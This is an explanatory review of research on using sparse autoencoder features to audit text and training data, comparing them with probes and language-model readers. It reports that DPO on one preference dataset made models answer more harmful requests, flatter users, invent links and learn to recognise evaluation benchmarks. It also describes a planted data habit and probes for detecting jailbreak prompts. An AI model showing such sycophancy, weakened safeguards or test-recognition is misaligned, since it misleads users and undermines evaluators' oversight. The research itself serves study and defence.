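DPO made all four models more willing to answer harmless requests, which was useful, but also more willing to answer harmful ones. The effect ranged from about one percentage point in Olmo 3 7B to twelve in Tülu 3 70B. All four models also scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests after DPO, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the greater willingness to answer harmful requests.

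The last two columns show two of the researchers' fixes. One drops the 5% of pairs in which the rejected reply refuses most clearly compared with the chosen one. The other, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs but adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta D+\lambda(s^{+}-s^{-})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the expression in square brackets in the original DPO loss, and $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected replies refuse. For this purpose $\lambda$ is negative. When the chosen reply complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is positive, which lowers the loss, so the model learns little from the pair. When the chosen reply is the refusal, the term is negative and the model learns more. This is why reward shaping could make the models safer than they had been before DPO.

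Bhalla and colleagues favor reward shaping, which gave the fewest harmful replies. But with it, three of the four models also left more harmless requests unanswered than they had before DPO. Dropping pairs had a smaller effect but kept most of the gain on harmless requests, so many developers might prefer it. The table shows each method at the best settings the researchers tried, so a new model might not do quite as well.

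Neither fix uses the SAE. The researchers measured refusal along a single direction, which they found by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The improvement after dropping pairs confirms that pairs rewarding compliance had weakened the safeguards, but it does not show that the feature clusters had identified the right pairs.

### Problems that the fixes barely changed

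The survey that starts from prompts found four narrower patterns in the chosen replies. Replies to questions about sensitive subjects, such as stigma in healthcare, contained more web links than the rejected ones. Replies to confused or pseudo-profound physics questions opened with praise for the user. When prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, the chosen replies contained the scene, while the rejected ones were refusals. In the fourth set, the chosen replies discussed well-known AI datasets in detail, which might teach a model to recognise the tests developers use on it.

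The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each habit and tested Llama 3.1 8B before DPO, after it, and after DPO with various fixes.

| Habit | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | Links that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Flattery on physics | Praise, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Pond fan fiction | Marks of the genre, from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
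| Recognising benchmarks | Benchmarks named correctly | 8% | 25% | 23% |

All four habits increased, as the survey had suggested. The increase in links was very large, and someone skimming the replies could mistake it for an improvement. The increase in flattery would also have been easy to miss, because the model's average score on 15 general tests of sycophancy hardly changed.

None of the fixes returned a habit to its pre-DPO level, and only the reduction in broken links was statistically significant. Removing 9,732 pairs whose chosen replies contained web addresses, almost 4% of the dataset, reduced the number of broken links by only 14%.

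These failures also weaken the claim that the survey traces a behavior to the data responsible. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the fan fiction cluster, the model's score was 3.91, slightly higher than with the cluster left in. When they removed the benchmark cluster, the model recognised 28% of benchmarks instead of 25%. If the removed pairs had been the main cause, both habits should have weakened. The researchers found a much larger set of similar fan fiction in the supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had already learned the habit there, and that DPO strengthened it through other pairs that encourage storytelling. If so, a cluster can predict a change without being its main source.

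Editing the data and retraining is the way to test whether particular training examples cause a change in behavior. Goodfire has used this check in a related method that works backwards from a trained model. They search for training examples whose activations resemble an observed change in behavior, then edit the dataset and retrain to see whether the change disappears.

### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately added a habit to the training data. They rewrote about 5% of the replies used for supervised fine-tuning to repeatedly use "goblin" as a metaphor, as in "memory goblins". They did the same to the chosen replies in about 5% of the preference pairs and left the matching rejected replies unaltered. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of standard test questions. Four fixes, applied during DPO, greatly reduced this.

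The paper supports the claim that the pipeline can fix a known problem, but not that it can find one, though Goodfire's post presents the experiment as proof of both. The researchers built the fixes using a direction for goblin talk that they had derived from separate generated examples, so they knew from the start what to look for. The paper describes no trial in which they had to use the survey to discover the goblin talk among Dolci's other pairs. Such a trial would be easy to run, and varying the number of planted pairs would show how rare a habit can be before the survey misses it.

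The goblin habit was also easy to remove because it consists of one word. Removing the affected tokens from training worked well for this habit but less well for broad traits such as formality or overconfidence, which the researchers planted in the same way.

### Who has checked the results

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models. In the post announcing the research, it invites readers to sign up for early access, but it is also fairly open about the failures and acknowledges that the fixes for links and flattery were only partial.

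Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo and released Dolci, responded on September 9, 2026. It repeated the findings with approval, including the weaker safeguards and the fish, and disputed none of them. It presented the work as an argument for publishing training data, since Goodfire could not otherwise have examined individual pairs. It did not announce a corrected version of Dolci or report any tests of its own.

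No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Much of the necessary material is public, including the dataset, the Olmo models from before and after DPO, and the tests of general ability. Anyone repeating the work would first have to settle some details, because the paper places its SAE on layer 24 in one passage and layer 20 in another, and describes the SAE's training text in two different ways.

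## What do feature counts miss or distort?

A count of zero does not prove that a concept is absent. If the feature labeled "complaint about late delivery" never fires in a set of emails, perhaps nobody complained. But the feature may miss the kind of complaint these customers make, a different feature may fire in its place, or the SAE may have no working feature for such complaints. The same faults also lower counts that are above zero, sometimes by more in one collection than in another. They can affect features whose labels look accurate, so they add to the errors that bad labels cause.

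### General features with gaps

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied these gaps using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6,510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1,085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

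The researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature encodes some of the information that the general one would otherwise encode. The "short" feature's direction has a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as that of feature 6,510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes about as much of the S direction, even though its label doesn't mention the first letter. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the right first letter fell sharply. Switching it off made little difference when they had first removed the S component from its direction.

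The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Using a separate feature for each direction gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single "short" feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. Because the word always starts with S, the reconstruction loses nothing.

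Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption on artificial data with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second fired only alongside the first, the SAE's version of the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. They also found absorption in every real SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the general feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

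Absorption lowers a general feature's count in a frequency table by the share of cases that more specific features have taken over. Counting documents instead of tokens reduces the undercount. If the feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", for example, the email will usually contain another S word that activates it. But if a concept comes up only once in a document and that mention is absorbed, the document isn't counted.

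### One concept in several rows

Splitting is a milder problem. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to understand, but neither row of a frequency table gives the letter's overall frequency. If one feature fires in 30% of documents and the other in 20%, the share with at least one of them could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. A researcher needs the document-by-feature matrix to find the exact share.

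The obvious remedy is to count a group of features as one. Chanin and colleagues checked whether a group was needed by training a small classifier on one feature, then on two, and so on. For "L", the second feature clearly improved the F1 score, while for "N" one feature was enough. Groups can also correct for absorption if they include the specific features, but those are harder to find because a label such as "the word 'short'" doesn't mention the general concept. Grouping also combines the features' false alarms, so ten features that each fire wrongly in 1% of documents can together wrongly mark up to 10% of the collection.

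Another remedy changes how the SAE is trained. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

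$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\big\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes. The formula leaves out a small extra term. The smallest dictionary's reconstruction can't use the specific features that come later, so a gap in one of its general features would raise the loss.

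In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features had a feature for female words that did not fire on "Lily", because a separate feature fired on that name instead. A nested SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature that still fired on the name. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary one. It also needed only one feature per first letter instead of three, but took about 50% longer to train.

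These are large improvements, but both absorption rates were measured on the first-letter task. It is still unknown how often a general feature for complaints fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cautions that nesting does not fully fix the faults of SAEs.

### How often features fire when they should

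A feature's top examples show where it fires, but not where it should have fired and didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 snippets on which the feature fires and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They left out the feature's description so that a bad description couldn't make a good feature look insensitive.

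Most features did well, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair, human raters compared some of them with the original snippets without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its original snippets. The figure for genuine snippets was 83%, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

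Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Nested SAEs showed the same decline, so fixing absorption on the letter task doesn't prevent it.

These averages are probably optimistic for a survey. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when they shortened the text. Together, these exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Ten of each remaining feature's 15 examples were the ones where it fired most strongly, so the new texts resemble clear cases, while a real collection also contains faint and unusual ones. And if a "starts with S" feature never fires on "short", its examples won't include that word, so the language model may never write a text that reveals the failure.

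### False differences between collections

If a feature misses the same share of cases everywhere, its counts are too low but comparisons still point the right way. The serious errors arise when the share differs between collections. Let $p$ be the true frequency of a concept, $s$ the detection rate (the share of documents with the concept in which the feature fires) and $a$ the false-alarm rate (the share of documents without the concept in which it fires anyway). The observed frequency is then

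$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

The label tests described earlier scored the label against the feature's firing. Here, $s$ and $a$ describe how well the feature's firing matches the actual presence of the concept in the text.

Suppose two shops each receive complaints about delivery in 10% of their emails. A general feature for such complaints has a gap, because a more specific feature fires when a courier leaves the parcel with a neighbor. Those cases make up a tenth of the complaints at shop A and half of them at shop B, so the general feature detects 90% of the complaints at A and 50% at B. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the counts are

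$$f_A = 0.9\times 0.1+0.01\times 0.9 = 9.9\% \qquad f_B = 0.5\times 0.1+0.01\times 0.9 = 5.9\%$$

A researcher would wrongly report that customers complain about delivery much more often at shop A. With 1,000 emails from each shop, the gap is more than three standard errors, and collecting more emails only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The statistical guarantees in Carlson's framework don't help, because the feature really does fire more often in A. The table adds two more invented cases, and the false alarm rate is 1% in every case.

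| True frequency, A and B | Detection rate, A and B | Observed frequency, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 90%, 50% | 9.9%, 5.9% |
| 10%, 18% | 90%, 50% | 9.9%, 9.8% |
| 0.1%, 0.2% | 90%, 90% | 1.09%, 1.18% |

In the second row, the feature counts miss a real difference of eight points. An LLM judge that rereads the documents, as in the comparison of chatbots, would catch the false difference in the first row but not the missed one in the second, because that feature has almost the same frequency in both collections and so never reaches the list of differences to check.

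In the third row, the concept is twice as common in B, but the observed frequency rises by only about 8% because more than nine out of ten hits in A are false alarms. For rare concepts, lowering the false-alarm rate, for instance by raising the firing threshold, matters more than catching the few cases still missed.

If $s$ and $a$ are known, the formula can be turned around:

$$p=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

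This gives 10% for both shops in the first row. But the rates have to come from the collections themselves, because applying one detection rate from general web text to both shops would leave most of the false difference in place. Detection can also differ for reasons other than absorption, such as language, slang or, as with the pooling rules, document length.

### Another run, another dictionary

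A count also depends on which SAE the researcher uses. SAE training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs so that matched features were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

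Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight.

Some unmatched features are still good. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the second SAE barely resembles it and responds to characters inside longer words. A survey of court documents could therefore find a pattern in citations with one SAE and miss it with the other, even though the two SAEs differ only in their random seed.

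Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, and most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The SAEs had only 16,384 features each, which may account for part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller SAEs.

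The unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less. Labels of unstable features mentioned substrings (pieces of words) 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The labels of stable features more often described phrases, grammatical constructions and broader meanings, which are what most surveys look for. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the label alone with 88% accuracy, so a researcher can get a rough idea of a feature's stability without training another SAE.

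Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features implies that two SAEs should agree on common features and differ on rare ones. They found that features common in both sets of training data were more likely to match. The disagreements still matter, because a researcher may be looking for a rare concept.

The practical remedy is to repeat the analysis with a second SAE, preferably one with a different size or reader model. Comparing the documents each SAE picks out is better than comparing the directions of its features, because counts depend on activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that activations are often unstable even where dictionaries look fairly stable. Agreement between two SAEs makes it less likely that a finding is an accident of training, but it doesn't prove the count is right, because both SAEs can miss the same things.

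Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make the SAE itself more stable. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Few users would have the compute to do this for a large reader model, but whoever publishes an SAE could do it once for everyone.

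### Training data, size and sparsity

An SAE can score well on reconstruction, a usual measure of quality, even though most of its features would change with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Extra data did not consistently reduce absorption.

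An SAE's training text also affects which concepts get features. A concept that rarely occurs in that text may never get one, as with the London boroughs missing from the Claude dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that training on specialized text, or giving more weight to examples the SAE reconstructs poorly, improves access to rare concepts. Dugan and colleagues' better results with adapted SAEs also support this.

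A feature can also exist in the dictionary without ever firing. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) explains how training produces these dead features. The ReLU function has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a feature whose input is negative on every training text gets no signal to change and stays dead. In an artificial test where the true directions were very similar, the top-$K$ method left more than 95% of the dictionary dead at typical settings, and the paper's own method reduced this to about 41%. Most training recipes include extra steps to revive dead features, but anyone who finds a count of zero should still check whether the feature fires on a few sentences that clearly have the property.

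Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features per token tend to have precise features that miss many cases, while SAEs with many active features catch more cases but produce more false alarms. In the simulations in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), when the number of active features was wrong for the data, features that should have been separate took on parts of other features that tended to occur with them. Such mixed features could make two concepts seem more closely linked in a co-occurrence search than they are.

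Size and sparsity also interact, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. They followed features for texts with the prefix "a" through SAEs of increasing size. For each longer prefix, the table gives the share of cases on which the best general feature fired.

| Dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 features | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

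In the larger dictionary, separate features took over most of "ab", "ap" and "as". Someone counting only the general feature would conclude that words with "a" had become much rarer. In much larger dictionaries, the general feature recovered, as the theory predicts.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries have less sensitive features. The difference may be because Peng and colleagues also let more features fire at once in their larger SAEs, from 32 per text up to 128. When they gave the small SAEs the higher number too, the dip disappeared. Tian and colleagues compared sizes at roughly the same number of active features, and they also found that allowing more active features raised sensitivity. So a large dictionary may be fine if enough of its features can fire. But the studies also differ in that Peng and colleagues used embeddings of whole texts.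 When several SAEs are available for one layer, as in Gemma Scope, a researcher can check whether a count holds at different sparsity levels.

### Concepts that don't fit one direction

A frequency table records a concept as present or absent, but some concepts vary by degree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at how Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colors and days of the week. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, called manifolds. For colors, one dimension of the surface corresponds to hue and another to lightness.

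An SAE can represent a curve with a small group of features that all stay active along the whole curve, with their strengths giving the position on it. It can also divide the curve into stretches, with a feature for each, which the researchers call tiling. Real SAEs mix the two, often using many overlapping features, some narrow and some broad.

Feature counts can be accurate and still describe a gradual shift poorly. For example, if the typical age in a collection of medical letters rises from 58 to 62, the count of a hypothetical feature for ages 60 to 70 could jump, while the count of a feature for ages 40 to 65 barely changes. An SAE trained with another seed might divide the ages differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason features differ between runs. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues fit this idea, since the unstable features of separate runs covered much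 the same region of the activation space even though they didn't match one by one.

The remedy is again to read features in groups. But grouping only features that fire together can separate two features for neighboring stretches of a curve, because they may rarely fire on the same token. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model from physics, which finds pairs that tend to exclude each other as well as pairs that occur together. It recovered the right groups on artificial data with known curves. On real models, they consider it the best available option but not a reliable one, because some features respond to several things at once.

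Some apparent curves may not be continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reexamined the activations for days of the week, which lie in order around a circle. If the circle were continuous, Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday. But stating the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as stating the time did. In nearly 50,000 web excerpts that ended in a day of the week, the activations formed seven clusters with little in between, so seven separate features would describe the days in these texts well. The study did not test ages or temperatures, which may differ.

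### What the SAE fails to rebuild

The features never account for the whole activation. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error:

$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

In the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, an ordinary SAE with 40 active features per token explained 72% of the variance in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and the nested one explained 70%. Both left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. That share doesn't measure how many concepts lack features, because the error may contain small leftovers of concepts that have good features, or whole concepts that have none.

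The loss appears to affect what features can detect. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the original activations, and no single SAE feature matched its F1 on average. If a probe finds a concept that the features miss, the reader model has represented the concept, but the SAE has lost it or spread it over many features. However, training a probe requires labeled examples of the concept.

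Allowing more active features reduces the reconstruction error but produces more false alarms. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better counts, as the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens showed.

### Checking a random sample by hand

All of these faults change either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, so a researcher can measure their combined effect, without knowing the cause, by reading some documents, including ones where the feature is inactive. Checking only documents where it is active, as most tools encourage, reveals false alarms but no misses.

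Let $u$ be the share of firing documents that really have the concept, and $v$ the share of silent documents that have it too. The true frequency is

$$p=f\,u+(1-f)\,v$$

In the two-shop example, the researcher could read 400 random emails from each shop: 100 where the feature fires and 300 where it does not. Among those 300, about 3 from shop A and 16 from shop B would be complaints. That difference alone should raise the suspicion that the feature misses more complaints from shop B. Putting the shares into the formula gives about 10% for both shops, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point for A and two and a half for B. Reading 800 emails in total is thus enough to remove the false gap of four points. Whoever reads the emails should not know which ones activated the feature, since that could influence borderline decisions.

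Misses are harder to measure for rare concepts. If a researcher reads 300 documents where the feature is inactive and finds no case of the concept, the true share among such documents could still be about 1%, which is ten times the frequency of a concept found in one document per thousand. Reading more random documents soon becomes impractical. The researcher can instead look where misses are most likely, such as in documents with related features or obvious keywords. Any cases found there prove that the feature misses some cases, but they can't be used to estimate how many more there are because the documents weren't chosen at random.

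## When are features better than probes, embeddings or a language model that reads the text?

A researcher who has to read hundreds of emails to correct a feature count might do better to use another method from the start. If the researcher can already name the property, a probe can learn it from labelled examples, or a language model can check each text for it. Two large comparisons in 2025 found that simpler methods usually beat SAE features at detecting such properties.

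### Detecting a concept that already has a name

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote replies that contained it, and ordinary replies from Gemma served as texts without it. The detectors could learn from 144 texts per concept and were tested on about 72 others, including hard negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

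The most accurate detector, DiffMean, is also one of the simplest. It takes the average activation over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and scores each token by how far its activation $\mathbf{x}$ points in the resulting direction:

$$\mathbf{w}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in P}\mathbf{x}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in N}\mathbf{x} \qquad \text{score}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

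$P$ and $N$ are the token activations from the two groups of training texts. The table gives the average AUC over two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | What it needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Labelled texts | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 0.940 |
| Language model that rates each text | A description | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | Labelled texts | 0.917 |
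| Word counts | Labelled texts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | A description | 0.695 |

The score in the last row looks especially poor because each concept was the feature's own label. But when the researchers used the training texts to choose a feature for each concept, the AUC rose to 0.917. The dictionary usually had a usable feature, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues blame the poor score partly on the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract properties. A survey that chooses features by their labels has the same problem.

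Word counts did about as well as the best-chosen features, so many concepts could probably be identified from the vocabulary of the generated texts. The ranking of methods changed little when only about 1% of the test texts had the concept, a proportion closer to that in a real collection.

AxBench also tested steering, where SAE features did far worse than prompting the model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that result. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised method, steering with those features worked almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Steering has little to do with surveys, but this result also suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the right feature.

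*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The 113 classification tasks, most of them built on existing datasets, include recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. For each task, the feature classifier used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation on the last token differed most between the two classes.

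For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, and checked whether including an SAE classifier among the options improved results on new test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever scored best on the test set. With plenty of training data, the SAE classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and the SAE classifier did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

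SAE classifiers also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because the feature does not fire on the French phrase. A survey that used this feature to compare English and French hotel reviews would undercount mentions of living rooms in the French ones.

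### How the choice of baseline changed the result

These tests used only the last token of each text, whereas surveys combine features over all tokens. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had found that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed classifiers trained on raw activations on one dataset, when both used maximum values over each text. But the maximum suits features much better than raw activations, because a high feature value usually means something. A single activation dimension has no clear meaning, so its maximum over a text is mostly noise. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that classifiers trained on these activation maximums work poorly.

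They therefore built a stronger one that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}) \qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q})}{\sum_s \exp(\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q})}$$

The learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ measures how far each token shows the property, and $\mathbf{q}$ sets how much each token counts.

| SAE classifier | Competing classifiers | Datasets where the SAE won |
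|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or learned attention | 8.7% |

A reader who saw only the second row would conclude that pooled features are often the better choice. The percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60 for this experiment. With either total, the whole reversal comes from a handful of datasets.

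*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on a baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that baselines matter but warn against explaining every disagreement this way. Another study that favored SAE classifiers differs from this one in pooling its features and in its data and classifiers.

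### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own test of SAEs before deciding in 2025 to put less effort into them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

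An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but a classifier using about 20 features could. That classifier did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

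The team did find features useful for cleaning its data. They revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, that a probe could have used as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, but kept them as a tool and listed generating hypotheses from labelled text among their promising uses.

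In a discussion of the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, not how good the SAEs were. He argued that even a perfect SAE might fail that test. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because the probe found a useful direction that the features did not capture.

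Anthropic's interpretability team announced a comparable shift in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move away from fully decomposing models into components and towards safety work that should produce useful results within about 18 months. The stated reasons are recent incidents of model misbehavior and the growing difficulty of monitoring models through their written reasoning. Neither team based its decision on how well features work for surveying text.

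### The argument from unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but argue that they concern a different kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept before the method runs, whereas a survey is meant to find the concepts. They expect SAEs to do worse at detection because a reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. The missing information matters less to someone looking for a few interesting properties among thousands, and a probe can't begin that search without examples.

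A study by Tjuatja and Neubig used features to compare two sizes of the open model OLMo 2. It found that the larger model was better at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few researchers would have thought to test for.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can check the texts for it directly and ignore the activations, so a bad feature produces a hypothesis that fails the check. This is an advantage over detection, where every misfire is an error in the result. But, as with the two shops, the check can't recover a difference that the features missed.

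Kantamneni and colleagues also tested discovery, which makes the division between the two kinds of task less clear. One of their datasets contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that fires mostly on full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice an accidental difference in the data, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile. It responded most strongly to punctuation, so its top examples would have revealed the same difference.

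A feature also helped reveal wrong labels in another dataset, whose sentences were marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression could find such errors too, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

A probe could find these problems because every text had a label. When a survey compares two collections, the collection each text comes from can also serve as its label. A researcher can train a probe to tell the collections apart and then read the passages it responds to most strongly. When Jiang and colleagues looked for differences between chatbots, they compared features with language models but not with a probe of this kind.

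Features list the differences between two collections separately, whereas a probe combines them into a single direction, so an obvious difference such as punctuation can hide the rest. A probe also needs labels or groups to train on, so it can't be used to search texts that have neither for properties that occur together.

Features can still be useful for known concepts, and Peng and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In the search tests described earlier, features beat dense embeddings at finding replies with certain named properties when no labelled examples were available.

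### Language models that list concepts themselves

A language model that reads the texts and proposes concepts is a stronger alternative to features. It needs no labels, so it can look for unknown concepts as well as known ones. In both the chatbot and the preference-data comparisons described earlier, a language model found things that the features had missed.

Features and language models that read the text tend to reveal different things. In Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, features led to specific hypotheses, such as asking a clarifying question, while language models proposed broader ones, such as flawed reasoning. A judgment like "flawed reasoning" may have no feature of its own, but a language model can describe it without one. Features are better suited to finding small, scattered habits, such as the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the Tülu 3 data. A language model reading a thousand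 texts at a time can miss a phrase that appears in only a few of them, whereas a feature count adds up every occurrence.

Several tools organise this kind of reading at scale. Anthropic's Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation, groups the summaries by their dense embeddings and uses Claude to name the groups. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets users search and group transcripts of AI agents by describing what they want to find. These tools are not limited to the features of a dictionary, but a summary keeps only what the model was told to include. If the model is told to summarise what the user wanted, it will probably omit a stock phrase at the end of the reply. Collecting several descriptions of each text, as Murray and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

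The published comparisons don't settle which approach is better. Jiang and colleagues built their own language-model baselines, which is always a concern, as the pooled classifiers showed. The baselines were based on earlier methods by Lisa Dunlap, a co-author, so the team knew these methods well. But they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, for most of the language-model work. A more capable model might notice more in the texts, but it would also write better labels for features, so the gap between the two approaches could grow or shrink.

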